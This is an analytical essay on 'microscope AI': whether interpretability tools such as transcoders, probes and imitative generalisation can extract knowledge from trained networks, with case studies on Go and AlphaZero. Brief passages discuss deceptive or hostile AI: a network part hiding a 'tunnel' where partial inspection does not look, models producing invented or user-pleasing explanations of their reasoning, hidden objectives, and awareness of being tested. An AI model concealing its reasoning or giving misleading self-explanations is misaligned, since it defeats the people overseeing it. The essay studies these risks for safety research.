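Ben Pace replied in a separate post, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He compared the users of a partly transparent AI system to prison staff who have prisoners working in the offices. If the staff can see into office block 17, they can make sure that the prisoners there do useful work, but prisoners who want to dig a tunnel will dig it in block 18. Similarly, tools that reveal some of a network's reasoning can make the network more useful without protecting its owners any better from a part of it that works against them. Shah replied that people should avoid building an adversary in the first place,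 and should try to secure a hostile and far more powerful system only as a last resort. He accepted that any detector of hostile reasoning would need a very low failure rate.

Pace's point matters less for the hospital's model than for what its owners do next, if their success with the microscope persuades them that they understand networks well enough to build agents. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computations and report finding no circuit for deception, though there could be one in the other 70 per cent.

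### Two levels of understanding

Byrnes distinguished understanding a trained model, which he considered great for safety, from understanding why a design works well, which he thought does a lot for capabilities and little for safety. Neural architecture search competes only with the second kind of understanding. Someone who studies the hospital's model to learn about kidneys is using the first kind and may have no interest in the second.

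Olah explained why interpretability might advance capabilities. Most machine learning experiments, he wrote, give the researcher only one or two bits of feedback, because all she learns is whether the error went up or down. A bit answers one yes-or-no question, so ten experiments that each give one bit can distinguish at most 1,024 designs. A researcher who understood the resulting model could see what had changed inside it and where, which might be orders of magnitude more informative. Olah expected interpretability to grow much faster once it could improve models in this way, and he granted that it would then also help capabilities.

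He didn't think the field was near that point in 2019. He expected interpretability to help with safety well before it sped up capabilities, because automated methods were so far ahead of deliberate design. He said he would be more careful if it already seemed to be speeding up capabilities. His best example of a gain in capabilities was an article on the checkerboard patterns that some networks leave in the images they generate, and even that gain was more in getting models to do what people intended than in benchmark scores.

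The later survey offers some indirect support. Barez and colleagues write that instructing a model in words often controls its behaviour better than intervening on its internals. Their claim is about controlling finished models, not designing new ones, so it doesn't settle whether Olah was right about the gap.

His argument that harm and benefit come together has a weakness, which Byrnes's distinction makes clear. Knowledge of the second kind is easy to share. If one team studied a network for a year and learned that adding neurons in a certain place improves it, a hundred other teams could copy the change in an afternoon without understanding their own networks any better. AI progress would then speed up without the shift in the field that was supposed to offset it.

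### Training for knowledge that people can use

All of this assumes that people first train a network and then try to extract its knowledge. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on the problem with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, described how people could instead search from the start for knowledge in a form they can use.

In her example, people want to label photographs of dogs but don't know the breeds. They have a labelled set, in which every husky happens to stand on snow, and an unlabelled set, in which some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky, which works perfectly on the first set but fails on the second.

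Imitative generalisation looks for a set of instructions z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". It chooses the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that somebody following them would give photograph x its correct label y. The sum runs over the labelled photographs. Because asking people about every candidate would take far too long, models learn to imitate their judgements.

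Suppose there are 100 photographs, and people using either the wolf rule or the snow rule would give each correct label a probability of 0.9. The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −10.5 for both rules, so the data don't favor either one. But if people give the wolf rule a prior probability of one in a hundred and the snow rule one in a million, adding the logarithms of the priors brings the totals to about −15.1 and −24.4, and the wolf rule scores higher. People then use it to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate their labels.

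The same method might have stopped the hospital from learning that patients whose blood was tested at night are in danger, a pattern that exists because doctors order night-time tests only for patients they are already worried about. A good form for z is hard to find. Barnes doubts that text could convey everything a model has learned about images, let alone protein folding. She considers using a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. The notes could be false, since a snow detector labelled "husky" fits the training photographs equally well. People would have to notice that a husky detector which ignores ears, tail and coat makes no sense.

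Barnes thinks the two proposals converge to a moderate degree. She considers microscope AI safe partly because nobody has to deploy anything like an agent, and partly because people inspect each piece of knowledge before using it, so they won't unknowingly rely on a concept that generalises badly. Imitative generalisation keeps some of the benefit of this inspection. People judge the instructions by using them, so the explanation is the same thing that produces the predictions, whereas an oracle could give a pleasing explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer.

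It also eases the limit on human speed, because the final model labels photographs as fast as any other network while copying what informed people would have said. But people then rely on the model's outputs, which makes it an oracle in the terms of 2019. Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and a later appraisal, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, says that "some details remain to be worked out" would be an understatement. Both proposals need the knowledge in a network to have some form that people can understand, and Barnes leaves open whether it always does.

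### Who does the looking

In 2019, discussions of microscope AI took for granted that human researchers would study the model. By 2025, some researchers were training models to do part of the explaining. Barez and colleagues call this introspective interpretability. They cite studies, including one by Joglekar and colleagues from that year, in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives or misaligned tendencies did so with high accuracy.

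A hospital could in principle train its model to list the signs it relies on, in words suited to a doctor or a chemist. But language models learn to write the kind of explanation people would write, which may not match what the network computes. Training that rewards helpful answers can make an invented explanation more convincing, and a model might also learn to produce the explanation its user would like. Yudkowsky raised this problem of a system choosing explanations for their effect on the user. Barez and colleagues therefore treat such reports as hypotheses that need independent tests. To test a report that the creatinine feature drives a forecast, researchers can switch the feature off and see whether the forecast changes.

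Other researchers have handed the work to a separate system. Typically, one language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what the feature appears to detect. A second uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts, and the description passes if the predictions match. More recent systems are full agents that choose among tools for probing, tracing and editing a network, run an experiment, and decide what to try next. Barez and colleagues describe how such an agent could uncover a concealed gender bias by finding where the network represents gender and testing whether it uses that information, with no person involved. They also report that existing tools for examining internals haven't yet given these agents a clear advantage over agents that only study a model's behaviour.

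Using a model to write the explanations is attractive because it scales, but people can check only a small share of them. In their survey, Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, for example 5 per cent. For a model with a million features, that is 50,000 explanations. At ten minutes each, the review would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They also warn that a single explaining model can repeat the same mistake across every feature, and that readers may trust a report too much because it looks thorough.

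Very little then remains of learning without agents, in the sense that Olah meant. The hospital's model still never acts, but the doctors depend on a second system that pursues a goal, chooses its own experiments and decides what to tell them. This agent needs access only to a frozen copy of the network, not to any patients. Its claims concern something that other people can examine, so the doctors can still check them, though this helps only as long as somebody does. A doctor can have the feature switched off, or run a trial, without having to trust the agent.

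Agents also change the dispute over capabilities. An agent could study a trained network, use its findings to design a better one, and repeat the process, so that Byrnes's first kind of understanding leads to the second without a person's involvement. Barez and colleagues warn of a related loop, in which automated interpretability improves the models that later do the interpreting, and errors accumulate. Olah was willing to accept faster progress because he expected it to come with a field of people who understood their models, but progress no longer depends on those people if agents do the understanding.

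## Whether people can understand what a strong model has learned

Microscope AI only works if people can understand what a network has learned. Olah thought this was possible even for very capable models. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, that belief was one of the biggest differences between him and many other people in AI safety. He had no proof, but he had a theory about how interpretability changes as models get stronger.

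### Olah's curve

Olah drew the theory as a graph of how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is. Ease of interpretation starts high, drops, climbs to a peak around human-level performance, then drops again.

The simple models at the left are easy to understand. A linear regression might estimate a house's price by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, then adding the results. Each number has an obvious meaning. The first, for example, is the price of an extra square metre.

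Somewhat stronger models are much messier. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match the real thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to explain networks by the mechanisms inside them, mentions image models that fit this theory because they identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A model with more capacity can represent the fish separately from the fingers, so its concepts get crisper and the model becomes easier to understand. Past the human level, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become alien.

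The post's evidence for the climb is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. This evidence is weak because the two networks differ in design as well as strength, and neither is near the right-hand end of the graph. Better evidence came later from CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to pair images with captions, which Olah described in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. One of its neurons responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and even the words "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes, and seems to stand for morning. Olah's team had not seen anything so abstract in earlier image models.

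Ofer asked whether AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program from DeepMind, would sit near the peak of the curve or far down the alien slope. Olah said he could only speculate wildly without a lot of time to study the network. He thought it must have abstractions that human Go players lack, but said ordinary image models also have abstractions that people lack until somebody works to understand them. On the downward slope, he expected to find ideas that would greatly help anyone who mastered them, though each would be harder to master than the last. He hoped people could still master AlphaGo's.

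Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network whose method was alien in this sense. It had learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person adds the numbers and subtracts twelve if necessary. The network used a Fourier transform, which here means treating each number as an angle on a circle and combining the angles with trigonometry. For example, the formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives the horizontal position of the sum. Researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. So alien methods can appear in tiny models, well to the left of where Olah's curve puts them. But this one turned out to be familiar mathematics, which is encouraging for his view of the slope.

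Hubinger thought that if the curve was roughly right, interpretability would stay useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not very far past it. That would be very useful if AI improves gradually, since people would then have some time near the peak. He also suspected that the curve drops at the end only because it is drawn for an unaided human overseer. He thought it might keep rising or level off at a high point with an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person with AI assistants.

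This suggestion helps more with checking a model than with learning from it. If reliable assistants report that an alien concept is harmless, the overseer can act on the report without understanding the concept. But someone who uses the model as a microscope has to understand the concept herself, and the assistants can only help by explaining it well.

### A program the size of Linux

Olah compared interpretability to reverse compilation. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a machine. Olah wanted to go the other way, treating a network's weights as the machine instructions and turning them into code that people can read. He accepted that this code might be gigantic, perhaps as long as the entire Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. But he thought it would be faithful to the network, and that people could produce it if they were willing to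 inspect every neuron. Much other interpretability work aimed only to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

The comparison with Linux is encouraging because thousands of programmers who each know part of the kernel can maintain it together, even though it has tens of millions of lines and probably nobody understands them all. However, programmers wrote the kernel for other programmers to read, and they divided it into modules and named the pieces. Training does not organize or label a network for human readers, so readers of a reverse-compiled network would have to find the modules and invent the names.

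Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code would give exactly the same output as the network for every input, or just that it would capture the important elements. He doubted the first was possible, because neural networks are continuous and code like the Linux kernel is discrete, and he didn't see how the second would work either. He wondered whether anyone could test the idea by reverse-compiling a toy network of about 100 neurons.

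Gabriel Goh, who had discussed his answer with Olah but didn't claim to speak for him, replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Exactly identical outputs are nearly impossible because computers round numbers. The Clarity team wanted "effectively identical" behaviour. His working definition was an interpretable network that can act as a drop-in replacement for the original "with no impact on final accuracy". Researchers could round weights or delete the ones that make no difference, but the team was not interested in interpretable approximations. He added that people can also understand numerical algorithms, such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in images. As for a test, the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and making progress.

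Goh's definition is useful because anyone can check it, but it is loose, because two networks can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If a network and its replacement each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and their errors have no photograph in common, they disagree about 200 photographs. The replacement passes Goh's test although it has learned something different, so people who studied it would be misled about what the original had learned. A stricter test would compare the two networks' answers on each photograph.

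Wei Dai also worried that reverse compilation combined with feedback on process would amount to "programming by nudging", in which people change a program a little at a time until it does what they want. This sounded very inefficient to him, unless Olah was assuming future models that learn from much less feedback. Goh replied but didn't address this. The objection applies to Olah's plan to train models on how they reach their answers, but not to microscope AI, where people only need to read the code.

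### Filan's doubts

In his review of the post, Daniel Filan was "intrigued but less convinced" by microscope AI. He thought the strongest argument against interpretability research concerned tractability, or whether people can understand powerful AI systems. The post's only argument that they can was that moderately superhuman systems will have fairly crisp, human-like concepts, and Filan found the evidence for this from image classifiers weak.

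He wrote that classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is difficult to reason about these concepts with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. Feature visualization, which searches for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, gives another reason for doubt. If the search is allowed to range widely enough, it produces bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. When a researcher restricts the search to natural-looking pictures and finds floppy ears, some of the clarity may therefore come from the restriction.

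Filan's next objection would hold even if the model's concepts were crisp, because a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to recover from the place where it is stored. People find their own concepts easy to understand, yet neuroscientists can't read the details of all of them off the brain's wiring and chemistry. Olah's curve describes how clear a model's concepts are, not how hard they are to extract, so this objection could stand even if the curve is entirely correct. The best reply is probably that experiments on artificial networks are much easier than experiments on brains, but that improves the odds of extracting the concepts without showing that it is possible.

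He also granted that Olah's team had since published real findings about the insides of networks. But the team had got these findings by manually inspecting all the weights and neurons, and he didn't expect this approach to scale. Overall, he thought there were promising directions, but not enough public evidence to convince readers who weren't prepared to defer to the optimists.

Olah had responded to doubts of this kind in 2019. Ben Pace had observed that Olah kept making progress and saw no principled reason why it should stop before full understanding, while another researcher, Jessica Taylor, had made little headway and saw no principled reason to expect success. Olah called this a fair description of his optimism, though his own first three years or so had involved a lot of dead ends. In his experience, critics would accept the progress on vision models and then say that models with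 some other property, such as language, planning, reinforcement learning or sheer size, were different. He thought this was reasonable, more so for some properties than for others. But he believed that nobody in 2013 had expected so much progress on vision models, and that many had thought really understanding them was impossible, so he saw some risk that people were moving the goalposts.

In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood probably had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters would contain four million pieces of that size. At one month per piece, one researcher would need more than 300,000 years to work through the whole model.

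Olah still gave several reasons for optimism. Large models might be easier to understand in some ways. Networks also contain repeated patterns, such as copies of one detector that respond to the same shape at different angles, and someone who understands one copy understands the rest. He thought such patterns could sometimes make the job ten times simpler. If the stakes were high enough, society might pay for an enormous amount of labour. And researchers might find larger structures, comparable to the tissues of a body, that they could study without examining every neuron.

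A tenfold saving on 300,000 years still leaves 30,000, so the first few reasons don't seem sufficient without either automation or the larger structures. Olah said that microscope AI was harder to achieve than agents or oracles. He described it as a stronger version of the best case, in which people understand "absolutely everything" inside a powerful system. People may not need to understand that much, since they can learn something from one part of a network without understanding the others, as his map of Wikipedia showed.

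### Interpretable replacements, 2025 and 2026

The plan to inspect every neuron had a problem that more labour couldn't fix, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things (they are "polysemantic"). Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Researchers therefore looked for better units. The dominant approach, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), is to fit an interpretable substitute for part of the network and study the substitute.

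One such substitute is the transcoder. Language models contain blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, but a penalty during training keeps most of its units at zero at any one time. Because only a few units are active, researchers have a better chance of working out what each one stands for. In a cross-layer transcoder, a unit can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

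*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which Olah and Shan Carter co-wrote, used a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. This experiment is close to a test of Goh's definition, and the result was mixed. Barez and colleagues report that the modified model and the original agreed on the most likely next word for only about 50 per cent of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text.

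A model has tens of thousands of possible next words, so a replacement that matches the original half the time has captured a great deal, though it is still far from able to stand in for the original. The figure also slightly overstates how well the method works, because the attention layers were still the original ones and 18 layers is small by current standards. Barez and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that larger transcoders do better, but note that there are few systematic studies of how fidelity changes with size.

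Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the transcoder's outputs in place of the originals everywhere, from a local one, which adds the transcoder's errors back in to recover the original outputs. A local replacement can match the original exactly on a given prompt, but this doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate. One that produced only zeros would also match exactly, because the correction would then contain everything. Local replacements are useful for tracing how a model handled one prompt, and the size of the correction shows how much of the computation the trace leaves out.

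Researchers have also built replacements for other kinds of network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests replacements for the network most like Goh's vision model, and they typically account for 89 to 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs of the blocks they imitate. This figure is one minus the ratio of the replacement's average squared error to the variance of the original outputs. It measures the match inside the network, not the accuracy of the final classification. Small errors in one layer change the input of the next, so a network can have good replacements at every layer and still give different answers from the original.

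People can see what is lost when transcoders replace parts of an image generator. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs in FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders at once, without any correction. The researchers compared the resulting images with the original model's on a fixed set of 512 prompts. In the examples shown, the overall composition, the placement of objects and the style survived, while the differences were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. An art historian might accept these losses, but they would worry someone hoping to learn from a model of medical scans, because the fine details may be what the model has learned that doctors don't know.

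*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) comes nearest to Ofer's question about game-playing programs. It describes replacements for both the attention layers and the MLPs. At every layer, the average error is less than 30 per cent of the size of the original output, and the replacement explains more than 60 per cent of the variance. Both figures can be true of the same layer. If an output is usually around 10 and varies by about 4 in either direction, an error of 2.5 is a quarter of the output but leaves 39 per cent of the variance unexplained (2.5² divided by 4²). The unexplained part could be noise or whatever makes the program better than its human opponents.

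*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how well a transcoder imitates its own layer, from replacement, which is how well the whole model works with the transcoders in place. These figures can make it hard to tell the two apart, and Goh cared about replacement. The paper measures replacement by whether the top predictions match and by the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the replacement give to each possible next word.

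The KL divergence corrects a weakness in the 50 per cent figure, which depends only on whether the top words match. Suppose the original gives "big" a probability of 0.51 and "large" 0.49, and the replacement gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Their top words differ, but the divergence is only about 0.0008. If the original gives one word 0.9 and another 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their top words agree but the divergence is about 0.23. Some of the disagreements on the Pile may therefore be near-ties, and the probabilities may differ substantially in some cases where the top words agree.

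The same paper sets a higher standard than Goh did. Its replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own, and changing something inside it should have the same effect as making that change in the original. The paper's subtitle also claims that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that is right, Olah's plan to read the neurons themselves was less naive than it later seemed.

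### When the outputs match but the workings differ

Even a replacement that passed Goh's test perfectly might work differently from the original, because two networks can produce identical outputs by different methods. Researchers studying the replacement may therefore find a mechanism that the original lacks, or miss one that it has. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem.

A model completing the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A cross-layer transcoder could instead link Dallas directly to Austin, since its units can skip layers. Its answer would match the model's, but someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the model had memorised one fact when it had combined two.

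Researchers can guard against this by intervening on the original. When they suppress the feature for Texas and put in one for California, the original model answers "Sacramento", as predicted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement is first of all an explanation of the replacement, and that matching the original's outputs is only evidence about behaviour. But the paper accepts that this experiment still provides some independent evidence, because a replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

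Another approach is to start with a network whose workings are known. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the output of each MLP is by construction a sum of a few known components. Transcoders had an error 3.8 times lower than sparse autoencoders, an older tool that learns only to reproduce a layer's output. The components transcoders found were also 52.6 per cent closer to the true ones by a standard measure of similarity. This is good evidence about which tool to prefer, but weaker evidence about ordinary models, which may not consist of such neat components.

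Some of the crispness seems to come from the tools. Barez and colleagues report that if researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, with different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Frequent, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Features can also have odd gaps. For example, one that seems to detect words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. Much of the unfamiliar knowledge would presumably be in the rare features, so anyone using these tools as a microscope should at least check that a finding reappears in a second training run.

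### How far the field has come

Sharkey and colleagues list extracting hidden knowledge from AI systems among the field's goals, and write that the field still has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of them. As a rough indication of that distance, Barez and colleagues write that the circuits researchers find typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour under study, and that many behaviours have no explanation at all.

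Size is a further problem. For a model with L layers of width d, a full set of cross-layer transcoders has about (ed²/2)(L² + 3L) weights, where e is the ratio of the transcoder's width to the model's. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an e of 32, that comes to roughly 300 billion weights, more than forty times as many as the model itself would have. This fits Olah's warning about gigantic code. Computing time is less of a problem. Transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, took about 3,844 hours on a single advanced chip, or about a day on 160 of them. But the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and Barez and colleagues consider the largest models out of reach for now.

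A sceptic can also point to research on very small networks. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, such as combining the rotations and reflections of a square. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that covers them. If three careful teams needed three attempts to explain a toy problem, a full account of a large language model seems a long way off.

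An optimist can see the same history as ordinary science, in which each account improves on the last, and can add that several of the obstacles on Olah's list have been at least partly overcome. Researchers now extract understandable features from language models with billions of parameters, and they have analyzed much of a strong chess-playing model. By 2026 several teams were measuring how far they fell short of Goh's definition, which had been a goal in 2019.

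The sceptical reading seems right about complete understanding, since none of the language model replacements described here comes close to Goh's standard. It is less persuasive about microscope use, because a feature that people can test against the world is worth having even if they don't understand the rest of the network. For now, the measurements rule out treating a replacement as a full record of what the model has learned. If a biologist can't find a pattern in the replacement, the original may still contain it.

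Researchers disagree about what to do next. Neel Nanda and others defend a pragmatic approach, in which people work on whatever is most likely to make AI safer and don't insist on full explanations. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that they could use to suppress its awareness of being tested. This let them see how the model behaves without that awareness, although they hadn't fully explained the mechanism. That is useful for safety, but it doesn't teach people anything about the world outside the model. Leo Gao defends the ambitious approach, which still aims to reverse-engineer the whole network. Microscope AI has more to gain from this approach, even if it never needs an explanation of the whole network.

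Gao and colleagues have also tried making networks readable from the start. After each training step they keep only the largest weights and set the others to zero, gradually keeping fewer until less than 1 per cent remain in the sparsest models. The circuits in these networks are much smaller than those in ordinary networks, and deleting parts of the network confirms that these circuits produce the behaviour being studied. However, the models are weaker and take much more compute to train. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of active weights. A general-purpose language model needs far more than that, though a model of a single disease might not.

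## What people have learned from inside models, and from their outputs

People may be able to learn something from a network without understanding all of it. In his review of the 2019 post, Daniel Filan suggested checking this with open-source Go programs that were stronger than AlphaGo and whose weights anyone could study. Go players had already learned a great deal from these programs, but as far as Filan knew, they had learned all of it from the programs' outputs.

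### Filan's Go test

In his review under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan describes what Go players had learned from programs' outputs. Seeing programs favour certain sequences of moves in the corners had changed players' minds about which side those sequences were good for. Players could also review a finished game using the program's estimated chance of winning after each possible move and how it would have continued. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge from the internals, although researchers had tried to visualize them. He linked two such papers, including *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019). He couldn't tell whether the approach had failed or hardly anyone had tried it, but he thought microscope AI should be useful for Go if it was promising at all.

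As far as he was aware, nobody even knew whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame. The late endgame is the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily, so it makes a good check. Late in a game, the stones divide the board into regions that no longer affect one another. Mathematicians use combinatorial game theory to treat each region as a small game and calculate how urgent a move there is.

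In the simplest case, a single move settles a region. Black ends up a points ahead there if Black moves first and b points ahead if White does. The region is worth (a + b)/2 to Black on average, and the urgency of moving there is (a − b)/2. Suppose one region has a = 6 and b = 0, and another has a = 3 and b = 1. Their urgencies are 3 and 1, so Black should start with the first region. White then takes the second, and Black is 6 + 1 = 7 points ahead. If Black starts with the second region, White takes the first and Black is only 3 + 0 = 3 points ahead.

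A researcher would therefore know what to look for. If a network uses this theory, something inside it should track how urgent each region is, and altering that should change the order in which the network plays in them. Good endgame moves wouldn't be enough to show that a network uses the theory, because a program can also find the right order by searching ahead. People already know the theory, so finding it inside a network wouldn't teach anyone to play better, but it would show that the tools can recover real knowledge. That would be reassuring before anyone used them to look for knowledge that nobody has.

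Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked for something less exact, the vocabulary of human players. Go players talk about ladders (zigzag chases across the board), walls, good and bad shape, and sente (having the initiative). The researchers collected 10,000 games with move-by-move comments and fed the positions into two Go networks that differed in design and training. They trained linear probes to predict features of the positions and comments from the networks' internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can only find information the network holds in a fairly accessible form.

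Simple patterns of stones appeared in the early layers, while the terms from the comments were easiest to extract from the later ones. This is useful for understanding Go networks, but players already knew the terms. Someone also has to choose in advance what a probe looks for, so probes are a poor tool for finding an idea that no player has had.

### Human ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Any human ideas in its network must therefore have arisen independently. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to look for such ideas. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was one of the researchers.

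The researchers studying AlphaZero defined a concept as a rule that gives every position a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from the chess program Stockfish, which used rules for judging a position, and wrote 116 more themselves. For a typical concept, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They repeated this for every layer of the network and for versions saved throughout its million training steps. They also ran the probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network, to see how much of the accuracy came from what AlphaZero had learned.

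For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. The weights in their formula settled close to the values that chess books teach beginners, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. Like the endgame test in Go, this mostly shows that the method can find something people already know to be right.

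Some findings were more about AlphaZero than about chess. In one common opening, the Ruy Lopez, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred the other reply. Someone who studied only one of these networks could easily have concluded that it had settled an old question in opening theory. This is an example of Olah's scratch on the lens. The remedy is to train the network again and check whether the finding holds, though that would be very expensive for a large model.

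The results also gave some reason to think AlphaZero had learned things people didn't know. The probes' accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers were choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the list of concepts. When the researchers split the network's activity into recurring patterns without naming any concepts first, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Stockfish's evaluation of threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's network during training, then harder again as AlphaZero got stronger.

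AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed differently from that of human players. Centuries ago, people nearly always moved the king's pawn first, and they tried more openings over time, while AlphaZero gave all twenty first moves about equal weight at the start and then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the human records come from fairly expert players and AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. They end by asking whether people could "go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new".

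### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took up that question in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Five of the six researchers had worked on the earlier study. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in March 2025.

They wanted concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, so they couldn't start from a list. Instead, they treated a concept as a vector, a particular direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for suitable ones in five steps:

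1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one of them 75 rating points stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two preferred different moves. (A player with a lead of 75 points should score about 61 per cent.) Knowledge that shows up in these positions probably arrived late in training.
2. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the internal activity along the continuation it preferred with the activity along worse ones. They looked for a vector v whose product with the activity was higher along the preferred line, and among the vectors that did this they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at zero.
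3. They found other positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a worse one. These served as examples of the concept.
4. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20 per cent of the examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. If it didn't learn, they dropped the concept.
5. They tried to rebuild the vector from patterns of activity that human games produce in the network, and again from patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, however many patterns they used.

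To illustrate the second step with three numbers instead of thousands, suppose the activity is (1, 4, 2) along the preferred line and (3, 1, 2) along the worse one. The dot product with the vector (0, 1, 0) is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, so the vector separates them using only one entry. The researchers reversed the comparison for plans that work by avoiding something.

The fourth step, concept selection, removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, which would leave about 17 in every thousand.

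The fifth step measures novelty only indirectly. A concept passes if it is poorly represented in a sample of grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may know ideas they rarely get to play, or avoid because opponents can exploit them. The comparison also takes place inside AlphaZero's network, which might represent some human ideas badly. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective and that most new concepts in chess will be closely related to old ones.

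One of their examples shows what a surviving concept looks like. White has to develop a bishop, and the grandmaster who studied the position put it on a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black attacks it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws Black's pawn away from its place in front of the king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

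Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles, which were example positions for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
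|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. One player described AlphaZero's moves as "something new", and one found another idea useful but "not natural".

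All four improved, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much the average could vary by chance. That standard error seems too low. With eight rises, two falls and a net gain of eleven puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average gain would still be larger than chance could easily produce, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and want a larger one.

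### The concept or the example moves

The grandmasters never saw the vectors, and nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept a puzzle belonged to. They saw positions and AlphaZero's moves, so they learned from well-chosen outputs that had been selected using the model's internals.

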